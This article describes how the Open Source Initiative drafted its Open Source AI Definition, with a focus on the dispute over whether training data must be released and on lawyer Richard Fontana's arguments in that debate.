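# Richard Fontana and the Open Source AI Definition

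## What the Open Source AI Definition requires and how it was written

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets out what the maker of an AI system must release before calling the system open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the US non-profit that maintains the older Open Source Definition for software and approves licences under it, published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. The main dispute during drafting was whether an open source AI system must come with its training data. The OSI settled on a compromise in which the maker must describe all the data in detail but need not release all of it.

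Richard Fontana, a critic of that compromise, is an open source licensing lawyer. He represented the Free Software Foundation while at the Software Freedom Law Center, and Red Hat Research Quarterly lists him as one of the three principal authors of version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), which requires anyone who distributes a modified program to provide its source code. He joined the software company Red Hat in 2008. He won the first board election in which the OSI's individual members chose a director, and sat on the board from 2013 to 2019. He largely oversaw the OSI's review of licences, according to his later candidate page, *Richard Fontana*. IBM, which owns Red Hat, took over its legal department in early 2026, and Fontana now works for IBM directly, as Brockmeier reported in *The exploitation paradox in open source* (2026). He took part in the public drafting of the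 OSAID and later campaigned for its repeal.

### The software standard behind it

The OSAID's aims come from free software. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies. The OSI shortens these to use, study, modify and share. Studying and changing a program requires its source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler turns into something a machine can run.

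The Open Source Definition (OSD), published in 1998, turns the same aims into ten criteria. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives a rationale for the three that matter here. OSD 2 requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Deliberately obscured code and the output of an intermediate tool do not count, because the clause is meant to make modification easy. OSD 5 forbids licences from discriminating against any person or group, and OSD 6 forbids them from excluding a field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. A program whose source code is all public therefore still fails the standard if its licence excludes a person, group or field of endeavour.

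Machine learning makes OSD 2 hard to apply. Developers train a language model rather than write it line by line. They gather training data (text, images or other material) and run a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. The weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model, and can change its behaviour by training it a little further on new material. But nobody can tell from the weights alone what the model learned from, or use them alone to rebuild it from the beginning. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that when the project began, nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form of an AI system was.

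### The drafting process

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began with podcasts and panel discussions in 2022. In early 2023 it proposed to its partners a process like the one that had produced GPLv3, to end in 2025. The partners thought this was too slow, because they feared that "open source AI" would become a generic term or that EU regulators would define it on their own. The board set a deadline of October 2024 and added two conditions, which the OSI describes in its report on the process. The definition needed support from developers, deployers, end users and people affected by AI decisions, and it had to come with examples of existing systems that met it. The second condition ruled out any definition so strict that nothing on the market could meet it.

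In autumn 2023 the OSI hired Mer Joyce's firm, Do Big Good, to run what it called co-design, a method in which the people who will use a standard or be affected by it help to write it. More than 50 volunteers took part. Staff of Mozilla, Creative Commons, Hugging Face, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon joined in a personal capacity, and Do Big Good sought out women, people of colour and participants from Africa, Asia and Latin America. At workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa, participants adapted the four freedoms to AI.

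In February 2024 four working groups each reviewed one system: Meta's Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or OpenCV. Two of the eight people in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta, and three of the six in the Pythia group worked for EleutherAI, which built Pythia. Members voted on which components from a list a person would need in order to use, study, modify and share the system. According to Mer Joyce of the Open Source Initiative, the organisers then compared each component's vote total with the average, rating it "required" if it had more than twice the average and "likely required" if it had one and a half to two times the average. Training code, model architecture and weights were rated "required". Training datasets were rated "maybe required", one step below "likely required".

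The OSI set the cutoff for required components just above the datasets. It acknowledged in its report that the cutoff was arbitrary, chosen to test whether a definition that didn't require datasets would still exclude systems such as Llama. The vote is therefore decent evidence that these volunteers ranked code above data, but weak evidence that they thought data unnecessary. The ballot was also flawed because only the Llama 2 group could cast negative votes, but the OSI recounted without those votes and got the same results.

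A public forum and a series of online town halls ran alongside the working groups. Anyone could open an account on the forum and comment. On the OSI's list of forum threads about the drafts, the longest is "Training data access", with 65 replies.

### From draft 0.0.6 to version 1.0

Draft 0.0.6, of 10 March 2024, required detailed information on how the developers had trained the system and listed the datasets themselves as optional. Draft 0.0.8, live by 29 April, kept the datasets optional. It introduced the term "data information" and required this information to be good enough for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system.

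Draft 0.0.9 followed in August. In the announcement, *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, the OSI called training data "a benefit, not a requirement", arguing that a finished model has already learned what it could from the data. One participant, who had been involved for about a year, replied in the forum thread that they could not endorse the draft because the notion of data information was weak and underspecified.

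The first release candidate, in early October, addressed part of that complaint by replacing the examples with a list of required disclosures. The second changed "a detailed description" of the data to "the complete description". Version 1.0, which the OSI presented at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh on 28 October, kept that wording. The table compares the 0.0.9 and final texts.

| Data information | Draft 0.0.9 (August 2024) | Version 1.0 (October 2024) |
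|---|---|---|
| Test | A skilled person "can recreate a substantially equivalent system using the same or similar data" | A skilled person "can build a substantially equivalent system" |
| Force of the details listed | Examples, "if used" | Items the maker "must include" |
| Description | The datasets used, their provenance, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning | "The complete description of all data used for training", including data the maker cannot share |
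| Where to get the data | No separate duty | A list of all public data and all data obtainable from third parties, with sources, "including for fee" |
| Terms for the information | Licences that comply with the OSD | OSI-approved terms |

Nearly all the tightening since version 0.0.9 concerns disclosure. Developers must disclose much more, but the information still only has to be enough for someone to build an equivalent system, not an identical one.

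### What a maker has to release

Under version 1.0 of the OSI's definition, exercising the four freedoms requires access to the preferred form for modifying a system, which consists of data information, code and parameters. The same requirements apply to a whole system, a model or a set of weights alone. A company that releases only the weights, a practice known as open weights, cannot call them "open source weights" under the definition.

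The maker must describe all the data it used, including where the data came from, its scope and characteristics, and how it was obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered. The maker must also provide the two lists of sources. The definition does not oblige the maker to distribute any dataset. The OSI's FAQ goes further. It sorts training data into four classes (open, public, obtainable and unshareable) and states that open data, meaning data that anyone may copy and reshare, "must be shared". In *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, Jordan Maris, the OSI's policy analyst in Brussels, likewise told his audience that the definition mandates sharing all the data that a maker legally and technically can share. That duty is substantial, but it would be easier to rely on if the definition itself stated it.

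The code requirement is the strictest of the three. The maker must release all the source code used to train and run the system under OSI-approved licences, and that code must show in full how the maker processed the data and trained the system. Some people think this is too strict. January 2025 slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) record the complaint that developers have made thousands of derivatives of Llama without any training code, and that none of the top commercial releases fit the definition.

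Parameters, including the weights, must be available under OSI-approved terms. The OSI wrote "terms" rather than "licences" because courts have not yet decided whether weights can be copyrighted. The terms, whatever their legal form, must leave people free to use, study, modify and share the parameters, but can require modified versions to carry the same terms. They may not make large companies ask for permission, as Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

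Volunteers tested the drafts on 13 systems, mostly in May 2024, but most of the volunteers could not finish because they could not find the documents they needed. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. While 0.0.8 was the current draft, the OSI wrote in *Explaining the concept of Data information* that Falcon would fail even with a better licence because it lacked data information. In its later FAQ, the OSI wrote that Falcon would probably pass if its legal terms changed. These conflicting assessments suggest that "sufficiently detailed", the definition's standard for data information, is not yet a precise measure.

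### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model to answer medical questions, using public web pages, journal articles bought from a publisher, and a hospital's private patient records. To call the model open source, the company must release the weights and all the code, including any program that removed names from the records or filtered out low-quality pages.

The company must list the web pages it used and where to find them. It may withhold its own copies of pages that it has no right to redistribute. Pages under a licence that allows resharing count as open data, so under the FAQ the company must share them, though the definition's text alone would require only a list. The OSI acknowledges that some of the pages will eventually disappear, leaving only the description.

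The company must identify the journal archive and say where to buy it, but it does not have to release the articles. Anyone who wants to repeat the training must pay the publisher. The OSI compares this to an open hardware design that includes a part people can buy.

The company may withhold every patient record, but it must fully describe the records and how it selected, labelled and processed them. In the OSI's illustration, the description must be detailed enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. An outsider can then substitute other records or drop the medical portion and retrain on the rest, though neither option reproduces the original model. It is hard to say whether either result would be "substantially equivalent", since the definition includes no measure of equivalence.

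However, the model would not qualify if the company concealed the publisher's name, treated its filtering code as a trade secret or barred rival hospitals from using the weights.

### The reasons for the compromise and the main objection

The OSI's case is largely legal. A developer who may lawfully train on a body of text often has no right to republish it, and privacy law protects health records. The OSI's favourite example is the Pile, the open dataset behind Pythia, which went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement but which people in Japan can apparently still share lawfully. If the definition required the dataset, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, or might have stopped being open source when the Pile went offline. Federated learning, a privacy technique, does not create a dataset that a maker could publish. The OSI also argued that because makers of closed models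 train on all of this restricted material, a rule that admitted only open data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. These cases show that a full-data rule would exclude some useful systems. They don't settle whether such systems should be called "open source", and the critics argued that they should not.

Three days after the release, Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, set out the main objection in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024). He argued that the public cannot reproduce how a system was made if its maker may withhold part of the training set, and so the OSI now applied "open source" to systems that deny users what the term had always promised. He blamed the insistence on positive examples, meaning existing systems that would qualify, because in a young field this favours whoever moved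 first. The OSI's own report supports his account of the method, since one hypothesis tested was whether leaving the dataset out of the requirements would let Pythia qualify while still excluding Grok, Phi and Llama. His further charge, that the process amplified companies with money at stake, fits the outcome less well, since the models of Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and X all failed. Kühn did not claim to know the right rule. He thought freely licensed public training sets were the ideal, expected a settled answer to take at least a decade, and wanted the OSI to reissue its text as recommendations. Sayeed Choudhury of the OSI board had already called the definition stable but "not permanent", as Brockmeier reported in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (2024). Kühn doubted that being open to revision would help, because once organisations rely on version 1.0, the OSI will find it very hard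 to tell them that their systems no longer qualify.

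## Is training data the source code of a model?

Kühn's objection relies on a comparison between training data and source code. Fontana had doubted that comparison months earlier in *Training data access*, a long forum thread that began before draft 0.0.6. The thread's sixth post is the first to argue against requiring data. No reply to it names the writer, but its arguments match those in later posts whose replies address Fontana, so he probably wrote it. The writer had no "settled view" on whether an open model needs accessible training data, but was "actually skeptical about this".

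### Whether freely licensed text is enough

The sixth post begins with a practical argument. If training data had to be available under free software terms, a developer would need those terms for every article, book and web page in the training set. The writer believed that nobody could train a capable language model from scratch on material known to be available under such terms, so the definition would cover only toys and research models of limited use. Admitting data under non-commercial licences would not solve the problem and would break with a basic principle of open source. The writer asked, "Am I misinformed about this?"

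Barker (2024), who criticised the OSAID for leaving out the data, accepted that all the truly open datasets together fell far short of what large models need. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, reported that nobody had yet trained a model on such data at a meaningful scale. Some of the obstacles they describe are clerical. For instance, about 480,000 American books are probably in the public domain because nobody renewed the copyright, but nobody has worked out which ones. A few small models trained on open data did exist by then. Willison (2024), in *New Pleias 1.0 LLMs trained exclusively on openly licensed data*, described a family with up to three billion parameters.

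The premise weakened during 2025. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues gathered eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books and program code. They used it to train two seven-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on two trillion. The one-trillion-token model beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Llama 1 7B, on more than half of the standard tests. It did well on knowledge and code but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because the collection contains few blogs and hobby sites. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a smaller model, trained on the same collection, that outperforms other open models of its size.

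But the supply is so limited that Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. Their model still trails Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model of similar size that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. The shortage is worse outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed German collection to date, at about 155 billion tokens.

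The word "known" in the premise also matters, because people often repost protected works under licences they had no right to grant, a practice called licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues left out several sources for this reason, yet the model card for *Comma v0.1-2T* still doesn't guarantee that all the training text was openly licensed. If read strictly, a rule that required free terms for all training data might exclude even a model built to satisfy it.

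Some stronger models have public training data, but data that anyone can download is often not free to reuse. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its seven-billion-parameter model scores 54.7 on a group of mathematics tests, compared with 67.2 for Qwen3 8B and 36.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Olmo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its Dolma training collection under an open licence, but that licence covers the collection and not the documents in it. *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the European consortium released Prelude 9B in December 2026 with its weights, data, code and training logs, but the same doubt about reuse applies to that data.

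The premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. A developer can now train a useful small model on freely licensed English text, but no such model comes near the scale of the systems that first drew users and policymakers to the subject.

*Does Open Source AI really exist?* quotes the blogger tante, who accepted that nobody will ever be able to download all the data behind today's systems, but concluded that those systems are simply not open source: "The fix is not to change the criteria." One participant in *Training data access* argued against this view. Almost any kind of program can be open source if its author wishes, they said, and a data requirement would end that, because other people's rights would stand in the way, not the author's choice. This is a real difference from ordinary software, and it makes the requirement unusually hard to meet, but it doesn't follow that users can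 do without the data.

### Fair use and other limits to copyright

Fair use is the US doctrine that permits some copying of copyrighted works without the owner's permission. The sixth post argued that open source has always depended in part on limits to copyright. For example, copyright does not protect what a program does, so free software developers could lawfully write their own versions of proprietary Unix tools. The writer asked why open source AI shouldn't take advantage of fair use if it also permits training on copyrighted text. A rule that demanded freely licensed data would prevent open source developers from relying on fair use in this way.

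Other countries have explicit exceptions. A participant in the thread quoted Article 30-4 of Japan's copyright law, which allows data analysis unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner's interests. The EU allows text and data mining, although rights holders can opt out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) relied on the EU exceptions to combine openly licensed collections with web text that copyright may protect. A rule that admitted only freely licensed data would exclude this model even if its training broke no law.

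The legal premise is less secure for the finished model. In *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, a critic observed that a digital camera also transforms what it records, yet copyright still protects the photograph. Developers were still making different assumptions in 2026. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) leaves out text under share-alike licences, which require adaptations to carry the same terms, in case a model counts as an adaptation of its data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, takes the opposite view but calls it "a position, not a settled legal question". *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) avoids the question by using two versions of its model. The private version was fine-tuned on 2,657 articles, and the public one on only the 1,431 articles with permissive licences. Both versions descend from Qwen3,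 whose training data Alibaba has not released.

The parallel with software is also incomplete. A programmer who lawfully imitates a proprietary tool writes their own source code and can share all of it, while a developer who lawfully trains on copyrighted books can share the weights and the code but not the books. Fair use may justify making the model, and the developer withholds the books because they have no right to republish them, but neither point settles whether the recipient needs the books. One participant in *[RFC] Separating concerns between Source Data and Processing Information* was content to call such systems "weights-available", by analogy with "source-available" software, which people can read but not freely reuse.

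### The system library exception

Fontana also argued from the history of the term "preferred form". OSD 2 took the phrase from section 3 of GPLv2, the 1991 version of the GNU General Public License. Like GPLv3, GPLv2 requires distributors to provide source code, which it defines as the preferred form of the work for making modifications. Section 3 also makes an exception for system libraries, the shared components that come with an operating system and that other programs use. In 1991, many people ran free programs on proprietary versions of Unix. Those programs needed the vendor's library, but the vendor kept its source secret, so the exception allowed distributors to leave that source out.

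In *Training data access*, Fontana argued that GPLv2, a quintessential open source licence, excuses distributors from supplying some code that the preferred form arguably includes. In his view, the OSI implicitly accepted that the source requirement has pragmatic limits when it borrowed GPLv2's wording. He suggested that the requirement might also have a limit for training data, since developers of large language models generally cannot supply theirs under free terms. He said he wouldn't overstate the analogy.

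A participant told Fontana that the two situations were almost opposite. Anyone able to run the program already has the system library and can swap it for another with no practical effect, whereas only a model's producer has its training data, and nobody can substitute other data and expect similar results. Fontana replied that in both situations there is material distributors cannot obtain and pass on, but conceded that the comparison was "not a perfect analogy by any stretch". He still thought it illustrated how pragmatic people had been about how much a distributor must provide.

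The objection seriously weakens the analogy. The exception covers peripheral components of a program whose own source is complete. GPLv2 has no general exemption for people who cannot supply source. If another legal obligation prevents a distributor from meeting the licence's conditions, section 7 bars them from distributing the program at all. The history therefore supports Fontana's claim that a source requirement needs a boundary, but training data does not fall outside that boundary just because it is difficult to supply.

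### Two developers and the same photographs

Some participants proposed a compromise called open access, which would require that anyone could download the training data for free and without registering, whatever licences applied to it. Fontana gave the example of two developers who train on the same dataset, which contains many photographs from the website Flickr. One publishes the dataset with the model and ignores any claims the photographers might have. The other believes that fair use covers the training but that publishing the photographs might infringe copyright, and so withholds them. Under an open access rule, only the first developer's model would qualify, even if the two models were identical.

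A supporter of open access admitted in *Training data access* that the idea was obscure in Fontana's case. They had settled on it because requiring fully free data would rule out "probably 99%" of existing models, while requiring no data at all would lose the spirit of open source.

For developers, the rule measures appetite for legal risk. Baack and colleagues define an open-access dataset as one that people can download "with no claim about license compliance", and note that developers' legal decisions vary greatly because their tolerance for risk does. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that publishing a dataset adds to the risk, since anyone can then search it for protected works. The rule also measures whether users can get the data. A researcher who wants to retrain the model can get the first developer's photographs but not the second's. That access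 is worth having, but it doesn't establish that the researcher has permission to use the photographs, and it may last only until somebody demands their removal.

Links could partly solve the second developer's problem. A participant in *On the current definition of Open Source AI* suggested linking to a fixed version of the data and adding a checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. The developer could list the photographs' addresses and checksums so that anyone could download the photographs from Flickr and check whether they had changed, though a checksum can't restore the original. The list of public sources that version 1.0 requires could serve a similar purpose. Zingg and colleagues accept such lists as open data if people can largely reconstruct the pool from them, but consider them weaker than the data itself because pages change and disappear.

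### Retraining, fine-tuning and study

In its summary of 23 February 2024, the Open Source Initiative recorded a disagreement about modifying models. One side held that people must know what data a model learned from before they are free to modify it. The other held that people can often modify a model without the original data, and each side was right about a different kind of modification.

One participant in *Training data access* pointed out that developers of large models that aim to be open usually make a new version by retraining completely, with changes to the dataset, the training process and the model's design. The participant concluded that the preferred form for such work includes the dataset, but added that outsiders mostly fine-tune, which means training the released weights a little further, and don't need the original data for that. Another participant described a developer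 who said "we need the data" but, when questioned further, did not need the original datasets to modify Llama 2 or Whisper and mainly wanted more good datasets for training and fine-tuning other systems.

The popularity of fine-tuning is weak evidence that people prefer it to retraining, because outsiders who don't have the original data cannot retrain. A 2025 proposal to Debian, the volunteer-run Linux distribution, objected that treating fine-tuning as the only preferred form excludes the "power users" who can rework a model at a deeper level. Still, even with the data, most people could not retrain a large model. Flink (2024), in *AI/ML Model and Pre-Trained Weight Packaging in Fedora*, noted that Llama 2 had taken 3.3 million hours of processor time and millions of dollars to train. But cost is a poor test of what counts as source. A commenter in *open weights open source* asked whether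 someone who had spent $100,000 on compiling a program could therefore call the compiled version open source.

Zingg and colleagues report that neither safety fine-tuning nor unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular material, robustly removes a model's weaknesses. Removing them robustly would probably require retraining the model.

The need for the original data is even clearer in research. One participant, who thought that leaving data out of the definition would be "a historical mistake", argued that without it nobody can run a controlled experiment. If a researcher changes a model's design and also trains it on different data, they cannot tell which change improved the result. Another participant replied that researchers measure improvement on a separate evaluation dataset. They do, but an evaluation shows only which model is better, not why. Kandpal and colleagues used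 this kind of control to test their own collection. They trained otherwise identical models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, so they could attribute the differences mainly to the data. They could not have included a dataset that its owner kept private.

The source code comparison is weakest when someone wants to understand a particular model. Source code fully describes a program and is itself a form of the program, as a participant in *Training data access* argued, whereas training data is a separate asset that leaves most of a model's behaviour unexplained. Zingg and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about security, noting that a few poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and that the datasets are too large for anyone to inspect thoroughly. Training the same model twice on the same data also produces different weights, so outsiders cannot easily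 confirm that the published data produced the published model. They can still search the data for particular things, such as test questions.

Training data does not describe a model as well as source code describes a program, but some of the most important changes people make to models require it. Someone adapting a model to legal documents would start from the weights, while someone who wants to see how removing a category of text changes the model would need the data. OSD 2 assumes that programmers share one preferred form for modifying a program. People who modify models have no single preferred form, so a definition has to specify which modifications it protects.

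### The advice to Fedora

Fontana soon faced a practical version of the question. A group of contributors to Fedora, a Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, wanted to package PyTorch, a machine learning library whose models often download weights on first use. In kaitlynabdo's request, *Packaging Weights/Pre-trained models for PyTorch*, the group asked Fedora's engineering steering committee what it could ship. The committee closed the request and sent the group to Fedora's legal mailing list. One member recalled that Red Hat's lawyers had already told the group this was a policy matter for the committee.

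Fontana answered on 26 February 2024, in *AI/ML Model and Pre-Trained Weight Packaging in Fedora*, that weights should count as "content", Fedora's category for material that is not clearly code, documentation, fonts or firmware. Fedora's examples of content include images and "nonfunctional data sets". Fontana said he wasn't sure what "nonfunctional" meant, but thought it fitted weights because they do nothing by themselves. The classification matters because Fedora accepts content, but not code, under licences that forbid modification. Fontana advised caution and a case-by-case approach to checking whether training data was acceptable. He thought it unlikely but possible that Fedora would refuse a model because of how its developer had trained it.

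He did not think the licence category settled whether weights resemble object code, the output of a compiler. Weights are also produced from something else, and he had referred the question to the engineering committee because he thought it might want to adopt the comparison. The committee apparently did not want to take a position. In a 2026 proposal, the French consultancy inno3 treats weights inside free software as functionally equivalent to object code, arguing that nobody can modify them without the information that produced them. Fine-tuning does modify weights without that information, though the comparison holds better for retraining.

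Fontana told Fedora's contributors about the OSI debate and said it did not decide their question. Fedora already ships firmware, the low-level software that runs inside hardware devices, without claiming it is open source. He thought Fedora need not make that claim about a package containing weights either, although it could not reasonably call itself entirely free and open source while it shipped firmware or content that nobody may modify.

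## What a minimum standard should demand, and what it should be called

Fontana could advise Fedora to ship weights without calling them open source. The OSI did not have that option, because it had set out to decide which AI systems deserve the name. In early 2024 he was also pressing the OSI on what a licence may forbid (OSD 5 and 6) and what a maker must disclose (OSD 2), two questions that participants in the drafting debate tended to treat as one.

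### More disclosure and looser terms

Fontana thought the OSI might be making its standard stricter in one way and looser in another than its standard for software, while keeping the old name. It seemed to be contemplating a "materially higher" standard of disclosure, but the open access proposal would have admitted data under non-free licences or with no licence at all. Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, replied that the OSI was not contemplating anything yet, since this was a public consultation and the board was not formally involved.

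The opening post of *Open Source to require documentation for the first time for AI?*, another thread on the OSI's forum, gives some support to the point about disclosure. It observes that the OSD has never required documentation. A company could strip every comment from very complicated firmware and still comply. Data information is a kind of documentation, so the OSAID requires something from model makers that programmers never had to supply. But anyone who regards training data as source code will see this requirement as a concession to model makers, since it lets them describe the data instead of releasing it.

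The worry about looser terms was reasonable at the time, because the legal terms for a model's parameters were still unclear. *Draft v.0.0.7 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, the announcement of a later draft, listed this as a known issue. Version 1.0 fixed it by requiring OSI-approved terms for everything except the training data itself.

### The old definition or a new name

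Fontana offered the OSI two options. It could say that the OSD already applied to machine learning models, including releases of weights, and publish a position on what OSD 2 requires of them. That would have kept the bans on discrimination in force without reopening them. He raised the idea again in February 2025 while moderating a panel at FOSDEM, a free software conference in Brussels. In the recording, *When is an AI system free/open?* (2025), he asks whether AI needs a new definition at all, since people have already applied the existing ones to things other than software.

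*Draft v.0.0.8 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments* gives the OSI's side of this argument. It explains that in practice the OSI applies the OSD to licences and assumes that a program with an approved licence is open source. It argues that the OSI could not do the same for machine learning, because using and changing a model takes a combination of components and a licence review would not reveal whether they were all there. This describes the OSI's practice fairly, but OSD 2 already covers more than the licence. A company that published only a compiled program under an approved licence would pass the licence review and still fail OSD 2. Fontana's approach would have narrowed the dispute over data to the reading of one clause, but it would not have ended the dispute either.

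He also suggested a different name. He mentioned "open models" and "open AI systems" but preferred a name without the word "open". He had doubted the word before. Red Hat Research Quarterly (2023) introduced an article he wrote with Sanjay Arora, an AI specialist at Red Hat, on whether it makes sense to call models "open".

Maffulli answered that the first, unpublished draft had used the term "machine learning", and that the private working group had pushed for "Open Source AI" because everybody was already using it. He called it "the term nobody likes", but said that legislators in the EU were among those using it and that the OSI had no power to impose new terms on the industry.

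An Italian participant in *Training data access* drew the opposite conclusion from the legislators' habits. The participant argued that governments rely on the OSI because they assume it won't change what "open source" means, so a standard that differs from the software one needs its own name. This seems the better argument. The term's popularity explains why the OSI had to address it, but the OSI could have said that most people were misusing it.

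In the same thread, Fontana wrote that the OSI could legitimately undertake a careful and radical rethinking of the OSD, and that he had briefly considered whether it should admit some "ethical source" licences, which restrict uses their authors consider harmful. The Italian participant called this a betrayal of everyone who had trusted the OSI. Fontana replied that he disagreed with himself too. He was bothered that a second standard shared the OSD's name while the connection between the two remained unexplained. The OSI acknowledged the question in its update of 11 March 2024 but put off answering it until the new definition was closer to complete.

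### Who counts as a stakeholder

Maffulli had described the process as entirely community-driven, with the OSI only convening a discussion. This made Fontana more worried. He asked in *Training data access* whether the OSI would abandon its principles if a majority of the "stakeholders", or just the most vocal of them, decided that open source AI licences could prohibit distribution. If that was possible, he did not want to take part and would work on his own definition.

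Fontana also wanted to know who the stakeholders were. He wasn't used to the term in free software policy and had no particular reason to think he was one. Some of them seemed to him to represent companies that had been misusing "open source" for their models. He asked whether the OSI would treat perpetrators of openwashing (calling something open when its terms fall short) as stakeholders in the definition of open source software.

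Fontana had a more technical concern about the drafts, which took their language from the Free Software Definition, the source of the four freedoms, and did not refer to the OSD. The OSD explicitly forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, while the Free Software Definition leaves this unstated, although the Free Software Foundation interprets it that way. Fontana wondered whether the choice of text gave the OSI room to drop its opposition to use restrictions. He did not object to the four freedoms themselves, and as a director had called for replacing the OSD with the Free Software Definition.

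His fear was plausible. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists a 2023 webinar on whether OpenRAIL licences should count as open source AI licences. These licences let people use and share a model but prohibit specified uses.

Maffulli replied that the board would never approve a definition like the one Fontana feared, and that no draft had come close to limiting distribution. The OSI had identified six categories of stakeholder, and Fontana fitted at least four. People already explain open source software by reciting the four freedoms, and the new document did the same. He did not address the question about openwashing.

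Maffulli was right about use restrictions. Meta's staff took part in the working groups, and Meta's licence still failed. But the board's veto guaranteed that result, which fits poorly with the claim that the OSI was merely convening. The board's demand for working examples also limited the debate about disclosure, and a comment in *A new draft of the Open Source AI Definition* predicted that the board would have little interest in a "purely aspirational" text. So the participants were never free to choose a definition that permitted use restrictions, or one that no system could meet.

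### The remarks of November 2024

Three weeks after the OSI released version 1.0, Fontana spoke at the Linux Foundation Member Summit in Napa, California. *Red Hat's take on open-source AI*, by the ZDNET journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, quotes him as asking what the equivalent of source code is for AI and answering, "That is not clear." Fontana added that some people believed training data had to be open, but that this was highly impractical for large language models and suggested that open source AI "may be a utopian aim at this stage".

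The quotations come only from this reporter, who places them in a panel discussion. The Linux Foundation's schedule (2024) instead lists Fontana as the only speaker in a half-hour session, *"Open" AI Perspectives*, just after Maffulli's question-and-answer session on the OSAID in the same room. The schedule has no abstract, so the exact wording of the quotations is uncertain, but their substance matches what Fontana wrote on the forum. At FOSDEM he also called what "source code" means for weights a very difficult issue.

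If hardly any large model can meet a data requirement, as the "utopian" remark suggests, the OSI could drop the requirement, or keep it and accept that open source AI barely exists yet. One participant in *Training data access* had predicted that a data requirement would leave no open source models except a few insignificant ones, or that the machine learning community would go on using "open source" without regard for the OSD, or both. That is a practical reason for a lower bar, since a standard can't protect anyone if everyone ignores it. A FOSDEM panellist gave free software advocates' long-standing reply that most people once couldn't recompile their operating system's kernel either, and the movement demanded the source code anyway.

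Fontana also warned, in Vaughan-Nichols's paraphrase, that makers who disclose their training data in detail risk becoming targets in a litigious environment. This objection goes further than his earlier one about republishing photographs. Version 1.0 requires even a maker who publishes no data to list its sources, and a copyright owner could use that list to decide whom to sue. The risk is real, but it counts for less when the maker has infringed someone's rights, because secrecy then keeps that person from finding out.

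He proposed starting with licences. He is quoted as saying that the OSD worked "because it set a floor, not a ceiling", and that AI definitions should put clear licensing ahead of impractical demands for transparency. A floor here is a minimum that every release must meet, though makers can offer more.

That is a good description of OSD 5 and 6, but the OSD's minimum also includes source code. Unless we know what counts as a model's source code, we can't say whether that minimum includes training data. The argument is therefore a reason to settle the licence question first. It can't show that the disclosure question is easy, and Fontana did not claim that it was.

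### Red Hat's threshold

Early in 2025 Red Hat, Fontana's employer, published its own minimum for open source AI, which was weights under an open source licence combined with open source software components. Chris Wright, the company's chief technology officer, wrote the statement, so it shows Red Hat's position and is only indirect evidence of Fontana's. Wright called the minimum a starting point and said it was not an attempt at a formal definition. Vaughan-Nichols reported that Red Hat had not endorsed the OSAID, though Mozilla, SUSE and others had.

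Wright argued that training data does not play the role of source code, because any one item has only a "tenuous and indirect connection" to the finished weights and most people who improve models work from the weights. He encouraged model makers to be more transparent but did not make it a condition.

The software half of the threshold is vague. Steve Watt, another Red Hat executive, repeated the threshold at a 2025 conference, and TFIR's *The Search for the Linux of AI* gives IBM's Granite models and vLLM, a program for running models, as examples. Judging by these examples, the software only has to run the model, whereas the OSAID also requires the code used to train it. The threshold is also convenient for Red Hat, which sells products built around Granite. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to check what the threshold leaves out.

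### Two models compared

Meta distributes Llama 3 under its own licence. Another developer might instead put its model's weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence, and publish software to run them, but keep the training data and training code secret.

| Standard | Llama 3 | Apache-licensed weights, secret data |
|---|---|---|
| OSD 5 and 6 (no discrimination) | Fails | Passes |
| OSD 2 (source code) | Depends on what counts as source | Depends on what counts as source |
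| OSAID 1.0 | Fails | Fails |
| Red Hat's threshold | Fails | Passes |

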